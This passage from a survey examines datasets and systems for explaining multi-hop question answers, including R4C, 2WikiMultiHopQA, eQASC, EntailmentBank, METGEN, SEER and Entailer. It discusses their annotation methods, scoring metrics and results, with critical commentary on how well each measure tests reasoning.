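A system that swaps the two men, and so names the son as the father, changes one character in each name, and its step scores 0.98. A system that correctly writes that the 7th Earl "is the son of" the 6th scores only 0.85, because it changes the relation as well as the names. Long names make this an extreme case, but the same thing can happen with dates, where one wrong digit lowers the score very little. Later researchers compared automatic scores of this kind with expert ratings.

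### Triples from a database

Ho and colleagues considered R4C too small for training a system to answer and explain together, so they built 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions, without text written by crowd workers. They used templates to turn existing Wikidata triples into questions. For example, Wikidata lists Summit Entertainment as the distributor of *La La Land* and Bernd Eichinger as a founder of Summit Entertainment. These triples give the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" and serve as its reference explanation. Other questions combine two relations by a rule, as in the grandfather example. The team checked 28 such rules by hand, working from the output of a program that searches databases for regularities.

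2WikiMultiHopQA reverses the order of work in R4C, where a person reads the text and then writes a triple. It starts with the triple, and a program looks for a sentence that might support it by checking whether the second entity's name appears. For instance, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the spouse of Rakel Dink, and the program found his name in a sentence that describes her as "head of the Hrant Dink Foundation". The triple is true, but nobody could derive the marriage from that sentence. Ho and colleagues filtered out many such cases but still found 8 mismatches in a random sample of 100.

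Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, later checked the whole dataset with a language model. The model extracted triples from the source passages, and a question failed if no path through those triples led to the answer. 4.5 percent of the training questions and 7.2 percent of the validation questions failed. Some may have failed only because the model missed a relation that is in the text.

People find it hard to reproduce explanations in the database's format. Ho and colleagues gave graduate students the list of permitted relations, and the students averaged 75.6 F1 on the triples, compared with 92.6 on the supporting sentences. The match with R4C's human score is a coincidence, since the two datasets score triples differently. The researchers suspect that the difficulty comes mostly from names, because a person can have several names in Wikidata and only one counts as correct. Their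 baseline model scored 16.7 on the same questions.

### A notation for the operations

Triples can state that one film came out in 1977 and another in 2011, but they cannot represent the operation that compares the years. In *R^3*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2020) designed a notation that includes the operation in the explanation. They applied it to more than 60,000 questions from DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage.

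One passage about an American football game mentions field goals of 48, 29 and 41 yards, and the question asks how many were over 40 yards. The explanation has three parts:

1. Parse the question into operations: count(filter(over 40 yards, field goals)).
2. Retrieve the values from the passage: 48, 29, 41.
3. Carry out the operations: the filter keeps 48 and 41, and the count is 2.

A computer can redo the third part exactly, so a reader only has to check that the operations match the question and the values are right. Annotators chose operations from a fixed list and selected spans of the question and passage instead of typing freely, and the software drafted the final part for them to correct. Wang and colleagues trained the annotators and tested them on prepared questions. Validators then reviewed random samples of the work, and an annotation passed if at least two of three approved it.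 The reported accuracy was 95.92 percent.

The notation is much less informative when a question doesn't involve numbers. "What event finalized the Lordship of Dernbach being transferred to nassau?" becomes a single operation, span, applied to most of the question's words. This is formal, but it doesn't explain how to find the event. Annotators also received the answer with the question, so they too were working towards a known result.

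### Does training on triples improve answers?

Researchers can use a large supply of triples to train a model to produce them. As described earlier, Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that training on answers, supporting sentences and triples together slightly improved performance on 2WikiMultiHopQA but did not protect against altered questions. Their separate results for each kind of training show that little of this gain came from the triples.

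They also trained a model on R4C, using one of the three derivations for each question. Training with supporting sentences but no triples raised answer F1 from 66.4 to 69.0, and using all three kinds of training raised it to 69.4. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the corresponding scores were 77.9, 78.7 and 79.4.

The evidence on shortcuts is mixed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding an unrelated sentence to each paragraph reduced the share of exactly correct answers by 13.4 percent for a model trained on answers alone and by 8.9 percent for one trained on everything. On the R4C questions, the model trained on everything had the larger drop, 5.1 percent compared with 3.0 percent. But that test had only 917 questions, and the model had barely learned to write R4C's triples. It got the full set exactly right for 6 percent of questions, compared with 46 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. One likely reason is that the crowd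 workers could word relations freely. Ho and colleagues counted 4,791 different relations in R4C, and 2,526 remained after they merged variants such as "is in" and "is located in the".

Training on triples somewhat hurt performance on the altered questions, which ask for an intermediate fact or reverse a comparison. The model trained on answers alone scored 46.1 F1 on the altered 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Adding triples lowered this to 39.4, and adding both triples and sentences gave 42.7.

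Ho and colleagues also counted how often the model got both the triples and the answer right on these questions. The model trained on answers and triples answered correctly 32.8 percent of the time when its triples were right, and their counts imply a rate of 32.5 percent when its triples were wrong. A correct explanation from this model therefore gave a user almost no extra reason to trust its answer. Correct explanations were slightly more informative for the model trained on all three tasks, which answered correctly 37.5 percent of the time with the right triples and 30.7 percent with the wrong ones.

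The researchers suggest several reasons. The model learned triples as a separate task, labelling the relation between two entities, which has little in common with answering a question in words. It also did not use the order of the steps. A different design might make better use of the triples, so the experiment is evidence against this way of training rather than against derivations in general.

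### Newer language models on the same questions

Current language models can write triples without special training, and they answer these questions far better than the models of 2020 did. After removing the questions that had failed their check, Kwon and colleagues had several models reason one triple at a time over ten passages per question. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, correctly answered 85 percent of a 2WikiMultiHopQA sample and 93 percent of a HotpotQA sample.

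They then added a second model, trained to check each triple against the passages and send back corrections. Averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, this raised the accuracy of five smaller open models from 76.7 to 85.6 percent. Asking the same models to check their own steps lowered it to 75.2. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 86.7 to 90.0 percent, though on MuSiQue it dropped from 82 to 80. With 100 questions per dataset, a change of two points could easily be due to chance. All these figures measure how often the answers were right, not what share of the accepted triples was sound.

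JEMHopQA, the dataset on which Ishii and colleagues found wrong derivations behind 31 percent of GPT-4's correct answers, is a Japanese counterpart to R4C. In *JEMHopQA*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues describe expanding it to 1,179 questions by adding examples written with a language model to those from crowd workers, and tightening the checks for errors. People increasingly review the steps in such datasets instead of writing them. Under the guidelines in *Omanic* (2026), which covers questions with up to four steps, annotators lay out the path and verify that each step uses the result of the one before. They also check that facts stay the same when the steps are combined, and give a poor rating if, say, "11 years" in one step has become "12 years" in the next. A similar check could have helped with RC-QED's three-step derivations.

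### The route a person found and the route a system took

A crowd-written derivation that passes these checks shows that the articles contain steps sufficient to reach the answer, because a person found them there. A system that writes similar steps may have reached its answer another way.

In *Summarize-then-Answer*, Inoue and colleagues tied the answer to the steps by using two models. The first, trained on R4C's derivations, wrote a short explanation, and the second answered the question using only that explanation. Judges found 72.5 percent of 200 explanations sufficient. The system answered 145 of the 200 questions correctly, but judges had found the explanation insufficient for 17 of those. A version that selected sentences instead of writing steps had 27 such cases among 151 correct answers. The written steps therefore allowed fewer shortcuts, but the second model could still sometimes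 reach the right answer from an explanation that didn't support it.

Other systems write the steps after they have an answer. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026), a small language model answers first and then has to explain, in triples, how it arrived at that answer. The researchers expect some triples to contain invented entities. They use the triples as search terms to find passages against which the model can check its first answer, so a triple only has to lead to the right article.

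## Reasoning chains judged by crowd workers: the QASC explanation datasets

Jhamtani and Clark had a program assemble possible explanations from existing sentences and paid crowd workers only to judge them, whereas R4C's workers wrote their derivations themselves. This produced nearly 100,000 explanations, both good and bad, for QASC (Question Answering via Sentence Composition), a set of school science questions.

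### Questions that don't name their steps

The wording of many multi-hop questions shows the steps needed to answer them. For "What nationality was James Miller's wife?", the reader has to find the wife and then her nationality. To answer "Does a suit of armor conduct electricity?", the reader has to think of asking what armor is made of, a step that isn't stated in the question. Jhamtani and Clark consider questions of this second kind harder and closer to what people naturally ask.

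Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *QASC*, collected 9,980 questions of this sort, each with eight answer options. One asks what differential heating of air can be harnessed for. The answer is electricity production, and it follows from two facts:

- Differential heating of air produces wind.
- Wind is used for producing electricity.

In the notation used earlier for the earls, the argument is:

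produces(heating, wind) ∧ used-for(wind, electricity) ⇒ harnessed-for(heating, electricity)

The question contains only the relation on the right, so a reader has to come up with both relations on the left and with wind, the concept that connects them.

To get such questions, the team gave each crowd worker one fact from a list of 928. The worker searched a corpus of 17 million web sentences for a second fact, combined the two into a new statement that left out at least one linking entity (here, wind), and turned the statement into a question. At least one wrong option had to fool one of two existing question-answering systems. Five other workers then tried each question, and the team removed any that two or more of these workers got wrong or found unanswerable. It later restored most of these questions with new wrong options.

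When Khot and colleagues examined 50 of the finished questions, 7 needed only one fact and 4 used neither of the two recorded facts. Only 2 of the other 39 named both relations, compared with 47 of 50 questions in a similar check of HotpotQA. The missing words also make the facts hard to find. A single search using the question and answer put both facts among the top ten sentences for 2.9 percent of questions. Searching again with new words from the first results raised this to 44.4 percent.

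### Ten candidate chains per answer

QASC gives one approved pair of facts for each question. Such a pair is a *reasoning chain*, an ordered list of sentences offered together as support for an answer. But an answer can have several good explanations, which is why R4C has three references per question. A dataset of only approved chains also gives a model no bad examples from which to learn what to reject.

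Jhamtani and Clark tried training a model on the approved chains, with chains retrieved for the wrong answer options as bad examples. This model was much worse than one trained on chains that people had judged. They suggest that a bad argument for a right answer may differ in kind from an argument for a wrong one.

Their main dataset, eQASC, therefore has up to ten chains for each correct answer. One question asks what can cause a forest fire, and the answer is static electricity. The search for chains has four steps:

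1. Search the corpus with the words of the question and answer, and keep the 20 best matches as first facts. "Static electricity can cause sparks" can serve as one.
2. For each first fact, retrieve four second facts. Each must contain a word from the question or answer that the first fact lacks, and a word from the first fact that the question and answer lack. "Sparks can start a forest fire" qualifies because it contains "forest" and "sparks".
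3. Discard any pair that doesn't mention part of the question and part of the answer.
4. Rank the remaining pairs, of which there are at most 80, by the sum of their search scores and keep the top ten.

A program then turns the question and answer into a statement, "Static electricity can cause a forest fire", which is the conclusion of the chain.

This procedure matches words, not meanings. One question asks what plucking a string results in, and the answer is sound waves. A chain for this question consists of "Plucked strings are another matter" and "matter vibrating can cause sound". The word "matter" connects the two sentences but means something different in each.

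### What the workers judged

Three workers judged each chain. They saw the question, the correct answer and the two facts, and decided whether the facts together seemed like a good explanation. They could also say that one fact was enough, that the question or answer made no sense, that the case was borderline, or that the chain needed another fact.

The form's single-fact options are worded as "yes", but Jhamtani and Clark count them as "no" because they wanted chains that use both facts, so a chain can count as invalid even if one of its sentences fully justifies the answer. In the instructions' example about flowers attracting bees, the sentence "How flowers attract honey bees and why they do it" makes the other fact unnecessary.

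The instructions also show how lenient the standard is. An approved chain for the answer that black objects absorb sunlight consists of two facts: black objects are the best heat absorbers, and absorbing sunlight causes objects to heat. Strictly speaking, this shows only that sunlight is one source of heat. Yet a chain about how limestone forms is rejected because it states that sedimentary rocks form by deposition but not that limestone is sedimentary. A chain about snow leopards' fur protecting them from the cold omits the fact that winter is cold. Workers had to decide which gaps a reader would fill without noticing, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

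The finished dataset has 98,780 chains, of which about 26 percent are valid. Pairs of workers agreed on whether a chain was valid 74 percent of the time, and on its exact category 45 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.37, which is usually described as fair. The team blocked workers who disagreed with the majority in more than a quarter of cases and had their work redone, which may have raised these figures.

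For 16 percent of the chains, the three workers chose three different categories. Jhamtani and Clark counted all of these chains as invalid, a choice they call conservative. The choice makes little difference, though, because at most one of the three workers can have said that the facts work together.

A more precise scale may help people agree. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) had annotators rate how well a set of premises supports a conclusion on a five-level scale. Its second-highest level allows only small flaws, such as a redundant premise or a minor gap that wouldn't trouble a lay reader. Raw agreement was 79 percent, versus 70 percent for the best of the earlier datasets compared. However, one of the paper's authors rated every item, so the gain may partly reflect who did the rating.

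### A classifier for chains

Jhamtani and Clark trained BERT to estimate the probability that a chain of two facts and a conclusion is valid. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that uses the search engine's score and one that measures how much a chain raises a question-answering model's confidence in the correct answer. The table gives results on the test questions. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

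| Method | F1 | AUC | Top-ranked chain is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Effect on a model's confidence | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| BERT classifier | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BERT classifier, generalized chains | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Highest possible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

For comparison, calling every chain valid would give an F1 of 0.39. The last column cannot exceed 0.76 because the search found no valid chain for 24 percent of the questions. When the search did find a valid chain, the classifier ranked one first about 72 percent of the time (0.55/0.76), compared with 62 percent for the search score.

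The confidence method's AUC was no better than chance. Jhamtani and Clark suggest that this is because all the retrieved chains are at least partly relevant. People were hardly more likely to accept a chain as a reason for the right answer if it had moved this model towards that answer.

A valid chain can't be ranked if the search doesn't find it, so the researchers also added QASC's approved chain to the pool whenever the search had missed it. With this addition, the version with generalized chains, described below, ranked a valid chain first for 82 percent of questions, up from 54 percent. They conclude that better retrieval would help most.

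That may be too optimistic. Only 24 percent of the questions had lacked a valid chain, so they can account for at most 24 of the 28 points gained. The rest must come from questions where the classifier had missed a valid chain. Approved chains are evidently easier for it to recognize, perhaps because half of each comes from a small, curated list of facts and the training data included thousands of them. A better search engine would mostly find ordinary web sentences, so the classifier might not recognize the resulting chains as easily.

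The classifier also worked on OpenBookQA, a similar set of science questions it was not trained on. To test this, Jhamtani and Clark built eOBQA, which has 998 judged chains, two per question, of which 9.5 percent are valid. The classifier's AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.58 for the search score. On questions with at least one valid chain, the classifier ranked a valid one first 85 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the version with generalized chains and 70 percent for the search score. Picking one of the two chains at random would succeed at least half the time. Because the set has only about 95 valid chains, the gap between 85 and 89 percent is at most four questions.

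### Replacing nouns with variables

The static electricity chain has a form that many other arguments share:

X can cause Y, and Y can start Z; therefore X can cause Z

Jhamtani and Clark call this a *generalized reasoning chain*. To make one, a program finds nouns that occur in at least two of the three sentences, together with any matching articles and adjectives before them, and replaces each with a variable. The researchers hoped that a model trained on such chains would learn which forms of argument work, regardless of topic.

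The variables can also make a bad argument easier to spot. One chain for the claim that sponges eat krill and plankton says that whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, and that sponges contain microscopic animals. The generalized version is:

Whales eat X, which are tiny Y, and Z contain microscopic Y; therefore Z eat X

The whales remain as the only named animal and have nothing to do with the conclusion.

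As the table shows, the classifier did almost as well with variables as with the original words. To test whether variables also made it more consistent, the researchers had crowd workers reword 855 valid chains while keeping them valid, for instance by changing "amphibians" to "frogs" throughout. On this set, called eQASC-perturbed, the classifier's score stayed exactly the same for 40.8 percent of the chains when it used variables and for 0.23 percent when it used the original words.

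Much of this difference results from the method. The workers changed words that occur in more than one sentence, and the program replaces repeated nouns with variables, so the classifier often received identical input before and after the change. Counting only exact matches also treats a score change of one thousandth the same as a reversed verdict. Because every rewording kept the chain valid, a model that gave all chains the same score would have been perfectly consistent.

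Variables also remove information that the classifier needs. Jhamtani and Clark examined 100 of its worst errors, half of them invalid chains that it had scored highly and half valid chains that it had scored low. They attribute 40 to 45 percent to over-generalization, as with this pattern:

X contains Y, and Z are in X; therefore Z are in Y

People may accept the chain "cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, so proteins are in nuclei", but they reject "smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog, so particulates are in ozone". When variables replace the nouns, both chains become "X contains Y and Z is in X, so Z is in Y", so the classifier has to give them the same score.

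Jhamtani and Clark explain this as a loss of context, but the chain about proteins is no better reasoned than the one about particulates, because something can be in a cell without being in its nucleus. The difference is that proteins do occur in nuclei. Someone who approves the protein chain and rejects the particulate one may be judging whether the conclusion is true rather than whether it follows from the premises.

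Another 20 to 30 percent of the errors arose when the program garbled the conclusion. For example, it turned a question about what octopuses use ink to hide from into "Octopuses do use sharks ink to hide from." No chain can support that sentence, but the workers had judged the original question and answer.

### Workers who already know the answer

The proteins example points to a wider problem with the labels. Jhamtani and Clark define a chain as valid if a person would reasonably conclude the answer from it. But the workers already knew the correct answer and judged whether the facts seemed like a good explanation for it, which is an easier test to pass.

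One chain that passed uses the premises that a tadpole changes into a frog and that the frog is a totem of metamorphosis to conclude that tadpoles undergo metamorphosis. The conclusion is true and the first premise nearly states it, but what frogs symbolize is irrelevant. A stricter standard would also exclude many of QASC's own approved chains. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) used formal logic to judge explanations from QASC and two other datasets, and found that on average only about a fifth were valid without redundancy.

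A test closer to the definition would give the two facts to readers who haven't been told the answer and have them choose among the eight options, much as crowd workers later had to answer from R4C's derivations alone. Some of the problem would remain, because many adults already know that static electricity can start fires.

The facts may also be wrong. Khot and colleagues filtered their web pages to remove foreign-language text, leftover formatting and similar noise, but none of the filters they describe checks whether a sentence is true. The eQASC workers could look things up online, but the questions on their form were about the reasoning, and there was no option for marking a fact as false.

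The datasets also limit chains to exactly two facts. This suits QASC's questions, which came from pairs of facts, but a chain that needs a third fact counts as invalid even if everything in it is relevant. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced entailment trees, which allow longer proofs with intermediate conclusions.

Finally, the search starts from the correct answer, so the chain about sparks can't show how a question-answering system chose static electricity over rain or microbes. Jhamtani and Clark want explanations for their own sake and don't claim that the chains improve answers.

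### A wider search for the approved chain

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Storks, Gao and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the keyword search used for eQASC by adding a method that can match sentences with similar meanings but different words. They too aimed only to justify answers.

The added method represents each fact, and each question with its answer, as a vector (a list of numbers). Training moves a question's vector close to those of its two approved facts. To build chains, the system retrieves five first facts, combines each with the question into a new vector, and uses that vector to retrieve two second facts. The hybrid system replaces up to a quarter of the keyword chains, starting with the lowest-ranked, with chains found by vectors. A language model, RoBERTa, then ranks the combined list, and the system keeps the top ten because few users would read all 200.

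| Search | Chains kept | Approved chain found |
|---|---|---|
| Original keyword search | 10 | 34.1% |
| Original keyword search | 200 | 40.2% |
| Wider keyword search | 200 | 49.3% |
| Vector search | 200 | 13.9% |
| Wider keyword and vector search | 200 | 51.1% |
| Wider keyword and vector search, ranked by RoBERTa | 10 | 36.4% |

Most of the improvement came from searching more widely with keywords, and most of it disappeared when the list was cut back to ten. The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points was measured on the validation questions, which the team also used to select its models. On the test questions, the gain was 2.3 points, or about 21 of the 920 questions.

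It is also unclear whether the hybrid system finds better explanations, because the measure counts only QASC's approved pair as a success. The original search found that pair for 34 percent of the test questions, but workers had accepted at least one of its ten chains for 76 percent. So for at least 42 percent of the questions, the search had found an acceptable explanation that this measure would count as a failure. eQASC exists largely to avoid this problem, but its labels cover only the chains that the original search returned. To measure the hybrid system properly, people would have had to judge its new chains.

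Storks and colleagues argue that explaining QASC's answers is harder than answering its questions. The best systems of the time answered up to 90 percent of the questions correctly, while only 76 percent of the questions have a valid chain in eQASC. But the 76 percent figure depends on one search engine and a limit of ten chains, so it doesn't measure how well a model can explain.

### QASC chains in experiments with language models

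Later researchers have used these chains mainly as test data. *ROSCOE* (2022), for example, introduced errors into eQASC chains to test whether automatic scores for reasoning would detect them.

Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, tested whether a model follows the facts it receives. One QASC question asks for an aquatic animal, and its facts say that all cnidarians are aquatic and that cnidarians include jellyfish. Zhang replaced the correct answer in facts like these with one of the wrong options, so that they supported that option instead. The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, answered 97 of 100 questions correctly with the true facts. With altered facts, it gave the answer they supported 75 percent of the time and kept the original answer 20 percent of the time. The facts clearly influenced most of its answers,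 but the model was already old when the paper appeared, so the result may not hold for current models.

Two studies from 2025 ran the chains through theorem provers, programs that check whether a conclusion follows by formal logic. In *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models translate each sentence of an eQASC chain into logical notation. With translations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the prover could derive the conclusion for 1.1 percent of the chains. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task reached 4.9 percent, or 33.1 percent when the prover could use any of 16 translations of each sentence.

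These figures don't mean that nearly all the chains are bad. For the forest fire chain, the prover would need both facts to use the same symbol for sparks, but models often use different symbols for the same thing. It would also need the unstated rule that whatever causes sparks can cause the fires that sparks start.

In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had language models fill such gaps. When a proof failed, the model received the failed step and rewrote the explanation, for up to ten rounds. Of 100 QASC explanations, 10 to 17 percent passed at first, depending on the model, and 68 to 90 percent passed after rewriting. The higher figures are for the rewritten explanations, which can contain premises that were not in the originals.

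## Experiments with systems that build entailment trees

A chain in eQASC has two facts and one conclusion, so there is only one step to check. Many science questions need more facts. If six or seven facts are given as a flat list, the reader has to work out which ones belong together and what each combination shows. In an *entailment tree*, every intermediate conclusion is a separate sentence linked to the statements it follows from.

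### From lists of facts to trees

Researchers already had a large supply of expert-written lists. For *WorldTree* (2018), Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues explained 1,680 exam questions from American elementary schools, and they had to decide how much detail to include. For example, thick bark is the answer to a question about what helps a tree survive a forest fire. A teacher may need to know only that bark is a protective covering. A pupil may also need to be told that thicker objects resist damage better, and a five-year-old that fire harms trees. The team aimed for slightly more detail than a five-year-old would need.

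Xie, Thiem and colleagues (2020), in *WorldTree V2*, expanded the collection to 5,114 questions and 9,216 facts. One annotator wrote each explanation and a second reviewed it. An explanation has about 6 facts on average and as many as 16. One question asks what petrified palm trees near glaciers are evidence of, and the answer is that the climate there was once tropical. Four of the seven facts in the explanation are, in slightly shortened form:

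- Petrified plants are fossils.
- Trees are plants.
- If a place has fossils of a plant or animal, that plant or animal once lived there.
- Palm trees usually live in tropical areas.

The explanation leaves out two conclusions that a reader has to draw: that the petrified palms are fossils, and from this that palm trees once grew near the glaciers. WorldTree links two facts if they share a word, such as "plant", but such a link doesn't show that one fact supports the other. Some facts, such as that slowing down means decreasing speed, are included only to provide the shared words. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) later examined how experts rate explanations built from these facts.

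*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* introduced EntailmentBank, which adds the missing intermediate conclusions. Three trained students built trees for 1,840 grade-school science questions, mostly from WorldTree facts. They started with the facts, called the leaves, and wrote intermediate conclusions until they reached a statement of the question and its answer. A different annotator reviewed each step, and the standard for a step was human judgement, as in eQASC. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole set took about 600 hours. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, though half the trees have only one or two steps and the largest has 17.

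The team also trained a model to write every sentence of a tree itself, including the facts. One question was whether cheese will melt in the fridge, with the answer that it won't because it will be too cold. The model's tree, slightly reworded, has three steps:

1. Anything put in a cold place stays cold, and a refrigerator cools things. Therefore, anything put in a refrigerator stays cold.
2. The cheese is in the refrigerator. Therefore, by step 1, the cheese stays cold.
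3. Cold objects don't melt in cold temperatures. Therefore, by step 2, the cheese won't melt.

A reader can check each step separately. Step 1 assumes that a device for cooling things is a cold place, which few people would dispute. Step 2 applies the resulting rule to the cheese. Step 3 also follows, but its new fact is false as a general rule, since ice cubes melt in a refrigerator. The tree shows that this error affects only the last conclusion. This tree was one of three good examples the team chose to print. The team judged about 35 percent of a random sample of this model's trees to be valid and more than a repetition of the question and answer.

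### Three tasks and their scores

In the main experiments, a model receives the question, the correct answer and some facts, and has to build the tree. The three tasks differ in the facts supplied:

- In the first, the model gets exactly the leaves of the reference tree.
- In the second, it gets those leaves mixed with 15 to 20 distractors.
- In the third, it has the whole corpus to draw on. The corpus is too long for the model to read, so a search program first picks 25 sentences.

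The team trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, to write the whole tree in one pass as a line of text. For example, it might write that sentences 2 and 5 give the conclusion "Eruptions block sunlight", and that this conclusion and sentence 4 together give the answer. The team called the trained model EntailmentWriter and tested it on 340 questions.

| Facts supplied | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediate conclusions (F1) | Entire tree correct |
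|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| With distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Whole corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

A step counts as correct only if it combines exactly the same statements as a step in the reference tree. A program measures how similar the wording of each intermediate conclusion is to the reference. The entire tree scores zero unless the leaves, steps and conclusions are all correct.

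Tree size explains much of the drop. With distractors, the model got 79 percent of the one-step trees entirely right, 18 percent of the two-step trees and about 2 percent of the longer ones. Of the 87 trees it got right, 69 had a single step.

Accumulating errors can't account for all of this. If each step had a 79 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, about 63 percent of two-step trees would be right. A longer tree also gives the model more ways to differ from the reference. Three facts can form 4 differently shaped trees, four facts 26 and five facts 236. Most of these would be bad arguments, but often more than one is good, and the dataset includes only one as the reference. If the reference combines three facts at once and the model combines two of them before adding the third, the model scores 100 for leaves and 0 for steps. When people judged 50 trees from the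 first task, they found 58 percent valid, well above the automatic score of about 35 percent. The sample is small, so the true share could be between the mid-forties and about 70 percent.

When models must use the whole corpus, the search program also limits their results. It found only 66 percent of the required sentences on average, and *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it missed at least one for 68 percent of the questions. A model that depends on those search results could therefore match the reference tree for at most about a third of the questions.

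The model also made many real mistakes. Of 100 steps examined from imperfect trees in the EntailmentBank paper, 30 were correct. Among the failures, the most common problems were conclusions that didn't follow (47 percent) and conclusions that merely repeated a premise (41 percent). For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model chose the right facts but concluded that the person outside can see the person inside, although the answer it was supposed to support was "no".

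### Building a tree from separate steps

When a model writes a tree in one pass, nothing stops it from using a fact in a step without citing it. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the work to several small models. METGEN builds a tree in rounds:

1. A controller scores the possible next steps, such as combining two particular facts, and selects the most promising.
2. A module carries out each selected step. It receives only the two statements to combine and writes a conclusion.
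3. The controller scores the results and keeps the best ten partial proofs for the next round.

Each module specializes in one kind of inference. *Substitution*, for example, applies a general statement to a particular case:

every x in X has property P; a is in X ⇒ a has property P

The module takes the facts that a planet's mass causes gravity on that planet and that the earth is a planet, and infers that the earth's mass causes gravity on the earth. Other modules combine the details of two facts or apply an if-then rule. All the modules can also work backwards from a conclusion and one premise to generate the missing premise, which then becomes the next thing to prove.

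Three students checked steps from METGEN and from a one-pass model of similar size. They judged 70 percent of METGEN's steps valid, compared with 38 percent for the one-pass model. Only 2 percent of METGEN's steps relied on an uncited premise, compared with 17 percent for the one-pass model, as one would expect if a module receives only the cited premises. The difference was smaller for entire trees. With distractors, 39 of METGEN's 100 trees were valid, compared with 26 of 100 for the one-pass model.

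The automatic score showed even less of the improvement. METGEN combines only two statements at a time, so it gets zero on the 26 percent of test questions whose reference tree has a step that combines more than two.

In *SEER*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its output. A step earned 1 if it matched the reference and −1 if it was wrong. Steps not used in the final tree earned −0.5, so that the model could explore without a heavy penalty. The table gives the share of trees that were entirely correct on the same 340 questions.

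| System | Relevant facts only | With distractors | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (11 billion parameters) | 35.3% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| METGEN | 37.0% | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| SEER | 40.6% | 34.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4, prompted | not reported | not reported | 10.5–11.0% |

SEER's lead over GPT-4 is six to eight trees. SEER was also trained on more than a thousand of the annotators' trees, while GPT-4 was only prompted, so part of the gap may come from SEER's familiarity with how the annotators arranged facts.

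Chen and colleagues found a much larger mismatch between answers and explanations on math word problems whose reference explanations are graphs. GPT-4 answered 94 percent of the problems correctly, but only 10 percent of its graphs matched the reference. SEER answered 21 percent correctly and matched 13 percent of the graphs. They attribute GPT-4's low graph score to hallucination. If that were the cause, most of its correct answers would come with faulty reasoning, which seems unlikely for problems of this kind. Any deviation from the reference scores zero, so the low score probably reflects differences in form at least as much as errors.

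### Working backwards from possible answers

These trees explain an answer that someone else has supplied. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system that uses trees to choose the answer. It turns each answer option into a statement and has a language model suggest premises that would entail it. The same model then scores each premise for truth and the step for whether the statement follows, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying these scores gives the score of the proof:

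proof score = score(premise 1) × score(premise 2) × score(step)

Suppose the model gives "A suit of armor conducts electricity" a score of only 0.60 when asked directly. It gives 0.98 to "A suit of armor is made of metal", 0.97 to "Metals conduct electricity" and 0.96 to the step. The proof then scores

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.91

which is higher than 0.60, so the proof has turned an uncertain statement into more certain ones. Entailer tries to prove the premises in the same way and keeps a further proof only if it raises the score. It stops after at most three levels and returns the option with the best proof. Tafjord and colleagues call a statement one of the model's "beliefs" if the model answers yes when asked whether it is true.

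EntailmentBank contains only good steps, so the researchers needed bad ones to train the scoring. To get them, they had an earlier version of Entailer generate proofs of wrong answers. One proof was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The step is valid, but its second premise is false. Crowd workers judged 3,673 such proofs and marked the truth of each premise separately from the validity of the step, a distinction the eQASC form didn't make.

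The best version of Entailer answered 75.2 percent of OpenBookQA's questions correctly, the same percentage as the model did when asked directly. On QuaRTz, another set of multiple-choice questions, it got 75.4 percent, compared with 74.1 percent when asked directly. The proofs therefore neither reduced accuracy nor noticeably improved it, and constructing them took about six minutes per question.

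Six people from the researchers' institute compared Entailer's proofs with explanations from an earlier system, Macaw. They found that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 percent of Entailer's proofs but in 34 percent of Macaw's explanations. These figures cover only one-step proofs of correct answers, which are probably the easiest to get right.

The researchers also examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the direct answer was right. A third of the errors came from a false premise, 47 percent from faulty reasoning, and the rest from faults in the questions. One proof claims that seeds are often inside a strawberry because seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. Both premises are true, but a strawberry's seeds are on the outside. A statement about a group can be applied to any one member only if it holds for every member, and "often" allows exceptions.

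Better checks on each step can improve both the proofs and the answers. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* used its five-level scale to rate about 1,000 steps proposed by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Only 27 percent reached the top two levels, and 49 percent had at least one irrelevant premise. In one step, the conclusion that Ordos City is in western China rested on the premises that the city is mostly rural and that China's rural areas are often in the west. A search program would normally filter these raw proposals, so their low ratings don't contradict the higher ratings for Entailer's finished proofs. The scale is also stricter than simply asking whether a conclusion follows.

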